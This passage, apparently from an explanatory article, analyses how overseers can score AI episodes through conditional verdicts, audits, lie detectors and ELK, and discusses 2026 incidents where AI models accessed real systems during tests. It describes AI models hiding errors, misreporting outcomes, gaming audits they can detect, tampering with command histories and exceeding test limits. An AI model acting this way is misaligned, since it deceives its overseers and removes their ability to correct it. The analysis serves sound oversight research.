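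They also prove that someone who understands "and", "or" and "not" correctly will still do so after ruling out possibilities. Someone who does not may still reason correctly about the possibilities that remain. This is encouraging for conditional questions, which also narrow what the overseer has to think about. But the theorem concerns people who learn that a possibility is false, and people may reason differently when they only suppose that it is false.

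If overseers make comparisons instead of giving scores, the comparisons have to link the cases, because they reveal only differences in value. If an overseer compares hidden errors only with each other, and visible errors only with each other, the developer could add 100 points to the estimated value of every hidden error and still fit every choice. The theorem of Lang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the developer knows the overseer's choice probabilities for every pair of observations.

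In practice, far fewer pairs are enough. Eight outcomes need at least seven comparisons, arranged so that a chain of them connects any outcome to any other. A simple way is to compare every case with the same reference run, which the overseer can see in full. For the empty log, the reference could be a run with a visible error. The reference should not be too far from the cases in value. In the driver example, a success is worth 15 points more than a visible failure, so by the Bradley–Terry formula an overseer would choose the failure about three times in ten million. No realistic amount of data could distinguish that gap from one of 20 points.

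### Choosing the cases

If the cases are too broad, the overseer has to guess again within each one. Suppose that some hidden failures leave the computer as it was and are worth −3, while others also break existing software and are worth −13. An overseer who thinks that 80% of hidden failures are harmless will give the whole case

$$0.8 \times (-3) + 0.2 \times (-13) = -5$$

Both kinds then score −5. This is below the −1 for a visible error, so the AI still learns not to hide failures, but it does not learn from these scores to avoid the damage.

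A broad case does no harm if everything in it has the same value. If values within a case never differ by more than $d$ points, each score is off by at most $d$, and the policy with the highest average score is at most $2d$ points worse than the best policy. Here $d$ is 10, and splitting hidden failures into harmless and damaging ones reduces it to zero.

Scoring by case is mathematically the same as ordinary RLHF with a log that also states the case, so the theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification still applies. If the AI learns a bad policy, it must be exploiting the overseer's guesses within some case, or sacrificing value to avoid a case that the overseer judges too harshly.

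Narrow cases take a long time to judge because there can be so many of them. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so at a minute per verdict an overseer would need about 17 hours to judge a single log. However, many combinations will be impossible. For example, there are eight combinations of whether the AI tried, whether it succeeded and whether it turned off error messages. If it did not try, the other two facts do not arise, which leaves five combinations. Only two of those are consistent with the empty log.

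The developer can also leave out facts that would not change the verdict. One way to find the facts that would is to ask overseers what they would want to know before judging the log. Their answers will have gaps, because an overseer unaware that a command can discard error messages will not ask whether it did.

The number of questions falls much further if the value of an episode is a sum of separate contributions, as Lang and Forré assume. Ten facts then require only 11 verdicts, one for an episode in which none of them holds and one for each fact on its own. The assumption fails for error messages. In the driver example, turning them off doesn't change the episode's value if the installation succeeds but lowers it if the installation fails, so the effects of the two facts don't add up. If every pair of facts can also have its own effect, the number of verdicts rises to 56, still far below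 1,024. The developer could test whether that is enough by asking about a few combinations of three or more facts and comparing the answers with the predicted sums.

If the developer knows which case is true but cannot reveal it, the overseer could judge that case along with a few decoys. An informed verdict is simpler when nothing prevents the developer from revealing the true case.

### States that nobody listed

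Any list of specific cases will miss something. Lang and Forré acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, since nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about. The developer can cover the remaining possibilities by adding a final case, "something else happened", but the overseer's verdict on it will be an average over whatever possibilities the overseer happens to imagine.

An incomplete list can make an AI behave worse than it would with single verdicts, even though it reduces the ambiguity. Suppose an overseer sees the empty log and thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI discarded its error messages with `2>/dev/null`, a 1% chance that it hid an error in some other way, and a 59% chance that it did not try. Every hidden error is worth −5. The single verdict is

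$$0.41 \times (-5) + 0.59 \times 0 = -2.05$$

This is below −1, so it discourages every way of hiding an error. Suppose instead that the developer lists only two cases, "the AI used `2>/dev/null`" and "something else happened". The verdict on the first case is −5. In the second, the chance of a hidden error is 1 in 60, so the verdict is about −0.08. An AI that hides its errors in a way nobody listed now scores −0.08 instead of −1, and training will favour it.

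The developer could avoid this mistake by listing "the AI hid an error by any means" as one case and "the AI did not try" as another. In general, it is safer to define cases by what makes them good or bad than by the technique the AI used. But cases defined this way are harder to resolve, because an engineer can search a command history for one known trick much more easily than for every possible way of hiding an error.

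Giving the final case a fixed low score would discourage unlisted tricks, but it would also punish an AI that found a new and good way to do the task. This is the same dilemma as with the empty log, but it affects fewer episodes. Leaving those episodes out of training doesn't solve it either. Training makes the AI less likely to repeat a visible error that scores below average, whereas an omitted episode has no effect, so the AI could still drift towards the unlisted trick.

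A better response is to treat "something else happened" as a reason to ask again. Whoever finds an unlisted state can describe it, an overseer can judge it, and the developer can add it to the list for later episodes. This works only if such discoveries are rare enough for people to keep up.

### Imitative generalisation

A proposal from AI safety research also asks people to make judgments under an assumption, but for a different purpose. Paul Christiano introduced it in *Learning the prior* (2020), and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) gives a simplified account.

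Barnes uses the example of a model that learns to identify dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. The model could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half. Both descriptions fit the labels equally well, but the second fails on a husky standing on grass. People would find the first far more plausible, even if they had never heard of huskies.

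The method searches for a written hypothesis $H$, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds, that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(H) + \sum_{(x, y)} \log P(y \mid x, H)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the hypothesis in itself. The second is the sum, over every labelled photograph $x$, of the log probability that people assign to the correct label $y$ when they assume the hypothesis is true. Suppose there are 100 photographs, and people assign 90% probability to each correct label whichever description of a husky they assume. The second term is then about −10.5 for both descriptions. If people find the wolf-like dog description 1,000 times as plausible as the white pixels description, its total is 6.9 higher, so it is selected. People then label new photographs assuming the selected hypothesis is true, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

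This would require far too many judgments for people to make by hand, so Christiano proposes training a model to predict them. The model is trained on the hypothesis currently under consideration, and training continues as the search moves to new ones. A reward model that predicts conditional verdicts would need similar updates, because the cases that come up most often will change as the AI's behaviour changes.

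In both methods, people reason from a supposition they haven't been told is true. With conditional verdicts, the supposition concerns one episode, and someone later checks it against a record of what happened. In imitative generalisation, it is a general account of how some part of the world works. The search selects this account for its plausibility and its fit to known examples, and no later step would reveal it if the account were false. People's estimates of plausibility also affect the result in imitative generalisation, because they decide between hypotheses that fit equally well, whereas the overseer's estimate of how likely each case is doesn't affect the score for conditional verdicts on single episodes.

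The proposal also shows how hard it can be to put a supposition into words. Christiano imagines hypotheses as long as a library of books, which no one could read. Two AI models could then debate what follows from the whole, citing only the short passages that matter. A case that depends on thousands of lines of command history can also be too long to read, and an overseer could use the same kind of help. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a model knows about images, let alone about how proteins fold. Similarly, a one-line case such as "the file contained private information" may leave out details in the file that would have changed the verdict.

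Barnes calls imitative generalisation a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, says it would be an understatement that some details still needed working out. In replies to readers, Christiano conceded that the hypothesis might have to resemble a neural network's internal parameters to hold as much knowledge as one. Another reader pointed out that a model could train on N human answers, go on to answer ten times as many questions, and give a catastrophic answer once in every 10N, so that it would probably give none during training. Christiano agreed that the method controls only the average quality of the answers. Similarly, a reward model that learns from conditional verdicts can predict them accurately on average and still be badly wrong about a rare case.

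## Establishing the true state and scoring overseers against it

Misjudging which case was true can do as much harm as a wrong verdict. If an engineer concludes that an AI did not try when it really hid an error, the episode scores 0 instead of −5. Developers can learn the true state from test environments, audits, later outcomes or the AI itself.

### Where the truth can come from

The designers of a test environment set its true state. Kaynar and colleagues, for example, knew which tool had failed in each run because they had broken it. Building such an environment takes work, but a program can then determine the true state in any number of episodes with little further effort and almost no error.

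However, the results may not carry over to real use. *ELK prize results* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, discusses training AIs to tell the truth in simulations, where developers always know the truth. The objections are that an AI that reports honestly in simulations might not do so elsewhere, and that a wide range of realistic simulations is prohibitively hard to build. An AI may also recognise when it is being tested, and could then leave its errors visible in tests but hide them everywhere else. The centre's executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated".

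Designers can also be wrong about the state they set when that state is an AI's belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models meant to hold hidden beliefs and lie about them. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs. One model was supposed to believe secretly that its user was female, but in new situations it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

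In an audit, someone examines records that the overseer did not see, such as the command history. This takes skilled labour for every episode, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full views with many partial ones that take less work. An auditor can misread a long history, and the history may have gaps. An AI that can edit or delete the records can defeat the audit altogether. Developers can add sensors or make existing ones harder to tamper with, but the Alignment Research Center is mainly interested in situations where nobody can prevent tampering.

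Waiting for an outcome takes little labour, but it may take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Outcomes are also noisy evidence, since a sound investment can lose money. Some never appear, as when a patient ignores the AI's advice and nobody learns what following it would have done. Sometimes the AI itself reports the outcome, and it can misreport it. Lang and colleagues imagine an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely tells the owner that their wealth is growing. They leave this possibility out of their model, in which the AI's actions affect what the overseer sees only by changing the environment.

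The easiest method is to ask the AI whether it hid an error. Questions can cover anything, including facts that no log records, but the AI's own score depends on its answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its questioners cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced it in 2021 with the example of a camera watching a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. An AI that predicts what will happen in the room may know about the screen, and the developers want to train a "reporter" that tells them what the AI knows.

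The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which answers according to what the AI believes, or a *human simulator*, which answers according to what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and then the developers don't know which answer to reward.

The same problem arises with the empty log. Suppose a developer asks the AI whether it hid an error and rewards answers that match an auditor's finding. An AI that predicts the auditor's finding will earn the full reward, even when the auditor is wrong.

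*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves two results about how an evaluator's mistakes affect the agents trained on its judgments. It calls an agent robustly capable if the agent acts optimally, by the standard it was trained on, no matter how its environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly, because honesty would lose reward whenever the evaluator was wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method does not favor some equally capable agents over others.

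The result for perfect feedback shows that there is a risk, but not how large it is. It does not rule out methods that favour honest agents for some other reason, such as what developers see inside the model. But it assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the problem could be harder without that assumption.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals, paid out $274,000, and described how each main type of proposal could fail. One proposal was to train an AI on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, label each judgment with the evaluator's level of care, and then ask for the judgment of an evaluator more careful than any in the data. The centre objected that the AI might learn how the labelled data was produced, and behave badly when given a label that this process could never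 have produced.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small scale. They trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, but also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers asked the model to respond for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that had not appeared in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these statements, although three of the nine training runs did not improve. This is encouraging, but the model probably knew the sums already, and anyone could check them. The centre's objection concerns questions that no evaluator in the training data can judge.

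### Reading the AI's internal states

Developers can also try to read an AI's beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, using a small classifier called a *probe*. A probe would be particularly useful for checking a statement such as "I do not know the answer", which is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on this exact sentence in *The Geometry of Lies*. Some detectors, built by comparing a model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters, mostly responded to the wording of a denial. Another compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. With each detector set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six compared caught more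 than 47% of the lies on any model.

Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On models told to lie, three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the same detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such training would make detection harder.

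Some results are better. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic technique that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The adapted method gives a model a question with several possible answers and reads from its internal states which one the model recognises. Balanced accuracy across eight models was between 0.70 and 0.87, where guessing would score 0.25, and recognition stayed high when a model was hiding the answer. A developer could try this with "the AI hid an error" and "the AI did not try" as the options, though what an AI did in an earlier task may be harder to read than its knowledge of a general fact. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports success with probes trained on an unusually varied set of falsehoods, but notes that earlier comparisons between probes and monitors that read only text gave mixed results. *Split Personality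 Training* (2026) instead trains a second personality inside the model to report on it.

The director of the Alignment Research Center is more pessimistic. According to *Returning to ARC*, nobody can tell from a model's activations when it has failed. The centre hopes to find explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour that are precise enough to predict when a model will stop telling the truth. The director gives this about a 10% chance of fully succeeding before AI makes the centre's work obsolete.

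### How much error training can tolerate

Resolution does not have to be perfect. Suppose it mistakes a hidden failure for no attempt with probability $e$. The average score for hiding an error is then

$$(1 - e) \times (-5) + e \times 0 = -5 + 5e$$

This is above −1, the score for a visible error, only if $e$ is greater than 0.8. Hiding a failure therefore scores better than leaving it visible only if resolution misses more than 80% of hidden failures. The threshold depends on how bad the overseer thinks hiding is, and would be 50% if a hidden failure were scored −2 instead of −5.

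Resolution can also misclassify an AI that did not try as one that hid an error. If this happens with probability $f$, not trying scores $-5f$ on average. When $f$ is above 20%, that is worse than the −1 for showing an error, so the AI again does better by making a pointless attempt and showing the error.

By this standard, a mediocre detector could be good enough. If a detector caught 47% of hidden failures and falsely accused 1% of honest episodes, hiding would score −2.35 on average and not trying would score −0.05. Training would then discourage both hiding and pointless attempts.

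The choice of threshold can undo this. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work. The probe separated falsified runs from neutral behaviour with an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. If it did equally well on hidden installation errors, hiding would score −2.84 on average at the looser threshold and −0.95 at the stricter one. A developer who tightened the threshold to avoid false accusations would end up teaching the AI to hide its errors. The probe also read the activations of a second model replaying the records, so it could not have detected anything that left no trace in the records.

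### How many episodes to audit

Suppose instead that audits are always right, but the developer can afford to audit only a share $a$ of episodes. The other empty logs keep the single verdict of −0.5, from an overseer with 10% suspicion. Hiding an error then scores on average

$$a \times (-5) + (1 - a) \times (-0.5) = -0.5 - 4.5a$$

This is below −1 if $a$ exceeds 1/9, so auditing slightly more than one episode in nine is enough to remove the incentive to hide. An AI that rightly did not try never averages less than −0.5, so it has no reason to make a pointless attempt.

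A more suspicious overseer would require more audits. At 40% suspicion, an unaudited empty log scores −2 and the AI never gains by hiding. But an AI that did not try averages $-2(1 - a)$ when the developer audits a fraction $a$ of episodes, so the developer must audit more than half of them to raise that average above −1.

Overseer errors and failures that audits miss also add up. If audits miss half of the hidden failures they examine, a trusting overseer needs audits on more than one episode in four, instead of one in nine, for hiding an error to score worse than showing it. If audits miss 80%, hiding and showing an error score the same even when every episode is audited.

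### An AI that can influence the audit

Both calculations treat the error rate and the audit rate as fixed, whatever the AI does. If the AI can influence either rate, the thresholds no longer hold.

Suppose the developer audits half of all episodes, far more than one in nine, but the AI can tell which ones are audited. It can show its errors in those episodes, for −1 each, and hide them in the rest, for −0.5 each. Its failures then average −0.75, compared with −1 if it always showed its errors. The AI can gain this way at any audit rate below 100%.

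An AI may also have several ways to hide an error. Suppose audits miss 30% of hidden failures overall but 90% of those hidden by one method. An error hidden that way scores −0.5 on average, so training will favour that method, and the 30% measured before training will be a poor estimate of the miss rate for the trained AI. The same applies to any detector that developers use in the training signal.

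The worst case is an AI that can alter the evidence. If it deletes its command history and the engineer concludes that it did not try, a hidden failure scores 0. Under a single verdict, hiding an error would have earned only −0.5. Conditional verdicts therefore increase the reward for misleading the person who establishes the true case, although they remove the reward for misleading the overseer. *Returning to ARC* describes the same danger on a larger scale: if developers penalise bad behaviour whenever they detect it, an AI trying to avoid penalties has a reason to prevent detection.

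Developers can make this harder by waiting until the AI has finished before randomly choosing which episodes to audit, and by keeping the command history on a machine the AI cannot write to. They can also keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. These measures don't help when the AI's own report is the only evidence.

### Why not wait for the truth?

If someone has to establish the truth anyway, the developer could wait for it, show it to the overseer and ask for an informed verdict. The overseer would not have to imagine the hidden facts, and nobody would have to list the possible cases.

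The chance that the truth will come late is a weak reason to ask for conditional verdicts in advance, because the developer still has to wait to learn which verdict applies. Asking early saves only the time the overseer takes to judge, perhaps a few minutes after months of waiting. It helps more if the overseer will have left by then, or if the developer needs a provisional score. For example, if audits found hidden errors in 30% of similar logs, the developer can weight the conditional verdicts by that rate and score the log −1.5, instead of relying on the overseer's own guess of 10%.

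Confidentiality is a better reason. An engineer with clearance can report that the AI hid an error without showing the overseer the files the AI was working on. The developer could ask the engineer for the verdict instead, but may want the judgment of someone without access. For example, the best judge of an AI's medical advice may be a specialist who has no right to read the patient's record.

Conditional verdicts can also save work, though most of the saving comes from sorting episodes into cases. Two verdicts can score 1,000 empty logs, whereas an overseer who had to see the truth about each would need to read 1,000 command histories. But developers could also reuse informed verdicts, by showing the overseer one hidden failure in full and applying the −5 to all the others. Only a conditional question can provide a verdict on something that has not happened yet. If the AI hides an error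 once in 10,000 episodes, a developer who wants an informed verdict has to find such an episode or stage one.

The remaining reply is that the overseer gives a conditional verdict before the outcome can sway it. People tend to judge the same decision more harshly if it turns out badly. This protection works only if the supposed case describes what the AI did, because "Suppose the patient died" could produce the same bias in advance. The developer could also get much of the same protection by showing the overseer everything the AI did but not what happened afterwards.

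If the developer can show overseers the truth, it is usually safer to do that before asking for a verdict, because people may judge an imagined case differently from a real one. The strongest reasons to ask for conditional verdicts in advance are that the overseer may never see the truth, or that the case is too rare to wait for.

### Scoring predictions

When a verdict is a prediction, we can test the overseer as well as the AI against the truth. One example is the question "Suppose the AI hid an error. How likely is it that the failed installation also broke existing software?" An engineer can find out whether it did, but there is no such check for the −5.

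A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty to a prediction based on the outcome. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) calls a rule *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected payoff by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Some plausible rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), someone who believes 20% minimises their expected penalty by reporting 0%.

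Squaring the distance fixes this. If the overseer believes the probability is $p$ and reports $f$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (p-f)^2$$

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the overseer cannot change it. The second is zero only if the report is truthful.

The prediction about broken software can be tested only if the AI did hide an error. If it did not, the developer cancels the score, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match does not take place. Suppose a bet costs $x$, pays 1 if the software broke, and is refunded if the AI hid nothing. If $q$ is the probability that it hid an error and $p$ the probability of damage if it did, the expected profit is

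$$q(p - x)$$

The bet is attractive whenever $x$ is below $p$, whatever the value of $q$, so the highest price the overseer would pay reveals $p$ alone. Without the refund, that price would be $q \times p$. An overseer who thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden error, and a 20% chance of damage if there was one, would then pay at most 0.02, which mixes two beliefs much as a single verdict mixes beliefs and values.

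### Rare cases and careless answers

Cancelling the score when a case turns out to be false keeps the truthful answer optimal but weakens the incentive to give it. Suppose an overseer believes the chance of damage in some case is 20% but carelessly reports 50%. If the case turns out to be true, this error of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the expected penalty. Allowing for the chance that the score is cancelled, the added penalty averages 0.045 if the case has probability 0.5, but only 0.0018 if it has probability 0.02. At $10 per point, the overseer loses an average of 45 cents for the common case and about 2 cents for the rare one. An overseer paid this way has little reason to think hard about rare cases, even though they may include the most serious failures. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) covers the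 extreme, in which a case never occurs and a false forecast about it goes unpunished.

One remedy is for the developer to stage hidden failures. If these account for half of the empty logs an overseer sees, the penalty for the careless answer rises from 0.0018 to 0.045. Overseers who know about the staging will become more suspicious of all empty logs, which would distort their single verdicts, but their conditional predictions need not change as long as the staged failures do damage about as often as real ones.

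Another remedy is to give more weight to predictions about rare cases. Wang and Pfeiffer study decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several possible actions. The organiser then picks one action at random, giving each some chance, and divides the payoffs by the probability of the chosen action. On average, this cancels the effect of rarity. A prediction about a case with a 2% chance counts 50 times as much, so the careless answer again loses 0.09 points on average. However, the overseer could now lose up to 50 points on one answer, and the calculation assumes that overseers care only about their average score.

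These inverse-probability weights also require the developer to know the probability. The organiser of a decision market sets this probability, but a developer would have to estimate the probability that an AI hid an error. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimates with the necessary properties exist. The weights are better suited to planted cases and random audits, where the developer sets the probability.

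The developer can apply the same weights to the AI's own scores. If only 1% of episodes are audited, the developer can multiply each audit's correction to the single verdict by 100. A hidden failure that an audit catches then scores −0.5 − 450 = −450.5, and hidden failures, audited or not, average −5. In theory this removes the need to audit one episode in nine, but such extreme scores would make training unstable.

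Overseers can also exploit a scoring rule if their answers affect which predictions get tested. Suppose a developer audits whichever of two logs the overseer considers more likely to conceal damage. The overseer believes the chance is 50% for the first log and 25% for the second. If it answers honestly, the developer audits the first log and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the first log, the developer audits the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The false report is never tested, and any damage concealed by the first log goes unnoticed. Boeken and colleagues give an example with the same numbers, adapted from earlier work, in which a forecaster steers a decision-maker towards the option that is easier to predict.

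They propose removing the advantage of easy questions by estimating how far the forecasts are from the true frequency. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed frequency in $n$ resolved episodes of a case, the estimated penalty is

$$(\hat{p} - f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n - 1}$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in the observed frequency. Suppose an overseer predicted damage in 20% of hidden failures, and 15 of 50 caused damage. The penalty is $0.01 - 0.21/49$, or about 0.006. An honest overseer's expected penalty is now zero for both logs, so it gains nothing by steering the audit towards the easier one. The formula needs at least two resolved episodes of each case, so it cannot score a prediction about something that has happened only once.

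## Judging by what was true or by what the AI knew

An engineer who finds out which case was true may learn something the AI did not know when it acted. The `2>/dev/null` in an AI's command is hidden only from the overseer, because the AI wrote it. But suppose an AI deletes some old files after its check finds a backup, and neither the AI nor the overseer can see that the backup is corrupt.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sort information by who has it. They call it actor information if only the decision-maker has it, judge information if only the person judging the decision has it, and joint information if both do. The discarded error messages are actor information until an engineer finds them. The corrupt backup becomes judge information, which the AI never had, so a verdict that depends on it rewards or punishes the AI for luck.

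A fact can also move from one group to another during an episode. If the AI learns after the deletion that the backup is corrupt, that still doesn't affect how good its decision to delete was, but it does matter for judging what the AI then tells the user.

### The backup example

Suppose deleting the files is worth +1 if a backup exists and −100 if none exists, and leaving them alone is worth 0. When the AI's check finds a backup, one exists 99.9% of the time.

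The developer can resolve verdicts on the state of the world, so that each deletion scores +1 or −100. Or the overseer can judge the deletion supposing only what the AI knew, which is that a check of this reliability had found a backup. Each deletion then scores

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 0.899$$

The scores that follow the world have the same average. This is true of any policy, because an AI can base its choices only on its evidence $e$, and

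$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid e]\,\big]$$

Luck can therefore add considerable noise to training, but it doesn't add bias. The standard deviation of a single score is about 3.2, so even the average of 1,000 deletions will typically be off by 0.1. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 goes wrong, which would make deleting files look entirely safe.

Scores based on the AI's evidence avoid this noise, but someone has to know how good the evidence is. If the check is right only 95% of the time and the overseer believes it is right 99.9% of the time, every deletion will score 0.899 when the true average is

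$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-100) = -4.05$$

Scores based on what the AI knew would not reveal the mistake, but scores based on what was true would reveal it after a few dozen deletions. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes and compare it to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck to learn what proportion are red.

The averages agree only if the developer resolves good and bad outcomes equally often, but people tend to investigate disasters. If engineers look into every lost file but only one successful deletion in 20, then 1,000 deletions yield about 50 scores of +1 and one of −100, for an average of about −1. An AI trained on those episodes alone will learn never to delete anything.

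Even with fair sampling, a score of −100 is a misleading verdict on what the AI did in one episode. An AI with the 95% check is reckless, because deleting files is worthwhile only if the chance of a backup is above 100/101, or about 99%. Yet it scores +1 in 19 out of 20 deletions, while the careful AI occasionally scores −100. Someone who reviewed one deletion by each could conclude that the careful AI was the dangerous one. A developer investigating a single incident can't average out such accidents the way training does.

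### Hiding bad luck and paying to show good luck

Lang and colleagues give an example in which a policy trained on partial observations learns to hide bad luck and to reveal good luck, even when revealing it has a downside. The backup example can illustrate how.

Suppose the overseer reads only the AI's report, and the AI finds out after each deletion whether the backup works. If the AI reports a loss, it scores −100. If it doesn't mention the backup, an overseer who knows the odds and suspects nothing gives it 0.899, so the AI learns not to report losses.

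Now suppose the overseer suspects that 5% of these silent reports conceal a loss. Silence then scores −4.05, which is unfair to an AI whose backup happened to be fine. That AI can prove the backup was fine by restoring all the files. If this wastes time worth 2 points, it lowers the true return from +1 to −1 but raises the score from −4.05 to −1, so the AI learns to do it every time. The two cases are the deceptive inflation and overjustification described earlier, except that the AI made no mistake in either.

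Resolving the verdict by what was true removes both incentives. A loss scores −100 whether or not the AI reports it, and the demonstration only lowers the score by 2 points. Resolving it by what the AI knew when it deleted the files also removes both incentives. But under either method, the overseer should give a separate verdict on the AI's report, because otherwise the AI gains nothing by telling the user that the files are gone.

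### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People let outcomes affect their judgment of a decision even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One was to give a man with chest pain a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Each student rated one version where the man lived and another where he died, placed far apart in the questionnaire. Across all such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

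The students might have suspected that a doctor knew more than the description said. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which 40 people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also judged someone who declined a gamble more harshly if they learned that it would have paid off.

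Outcome bias differs from *hindsight bias*, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Baron and Hershey ruled out hindsight bias by stating the probabilities, but an audit of an AI would be open to both biases. An engineer who has just found the corrupt backup may decide that the AI's check was obviously inadequate, and the overseer may then be harsher because the files are gone. The developer could reduce hindsight bias by having someone who does not know the outcome judge the AI's evidence.

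Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could adjust their rating to fit an earlier one. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made it, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The corresponding differences in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, although Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across the two designs. Neither experiment included a version with no outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from praise for success or blame for failure.

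Most participants in the replication did not share the students' principle. Only 44 said outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher. The rest were neutral or thought outcomes should count, though they answered this question after giving their rating and may have been justifying it. A developer who recruits overseers online should therefore not assume that these overseers are trying to ignore luck.

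### Whether fixing verdicts in advance helps

Fixing a verdict in advance keeps the actual outcome from biasing it, but a supposed outcome still can. The participants in these experiments judged written descriptions, and no real patient had died. An overseer asked to suppose that there was no backup is in much the same position. If the cases are outcomes, each verdict fixed in advance will probably be biased by the outcome it supposes.

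Asking the same person about both outcomes may help. Baron and Hershey's students gave equal ratings in 46.4% of the 140 pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating. They still favoured the successful version in 44.3% of pairs and the failed one in 9.3%. The researchers had placed matching cases as far apart as they could. A developer could put them side by side to make consistency easier, but these experiments did not test that.

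Whether a gap between the two verdicts is a bias depends on what the overseer was asked. If it was asked how good the result was, +1 and −100 are the right answers. But if it was asked how good the decision was, the verdicts should be equal, provided the AI being judged had the same evidence in both cases.

Mixing the two can have bizarre results. Suppose a developer trained a medical AI on the physician ratings from the replication, scoring a successful operation 1.81, a death 0.45, and not operating 0. Operating would always score higher than not operating, even if the patient was certain to die. People gave the failed operation a positive rating because they knew the risk was only 8%, but the AI would get the same score for a death at any level of risk.

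So the cases should cover what might be true of the world when overseers judge results, and what evidence the AI might have had when they judge decisions. The wording of the question can also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions reduced outcome bias.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers faced this choice in 2026, when several AI models acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

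A similar incident took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the worst of these runs caused no real-world harm but still treats it as serious, whereas a verdict based only on the result would have missed it.

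An overseer who has to judge such a run could be asked for a verdict supposing that the systems were simulated, and another supposing that they were real. The obvious answers are "acceptable" and "harmful". A third question, about whether the AI had evidence that the systems were real, cuts across the other two, so a complete set of cases has four members. The verdicts here are illustrative:

| | Evidence pointed to a simulation | Evidence pointed to real systems |
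|---|---|---|
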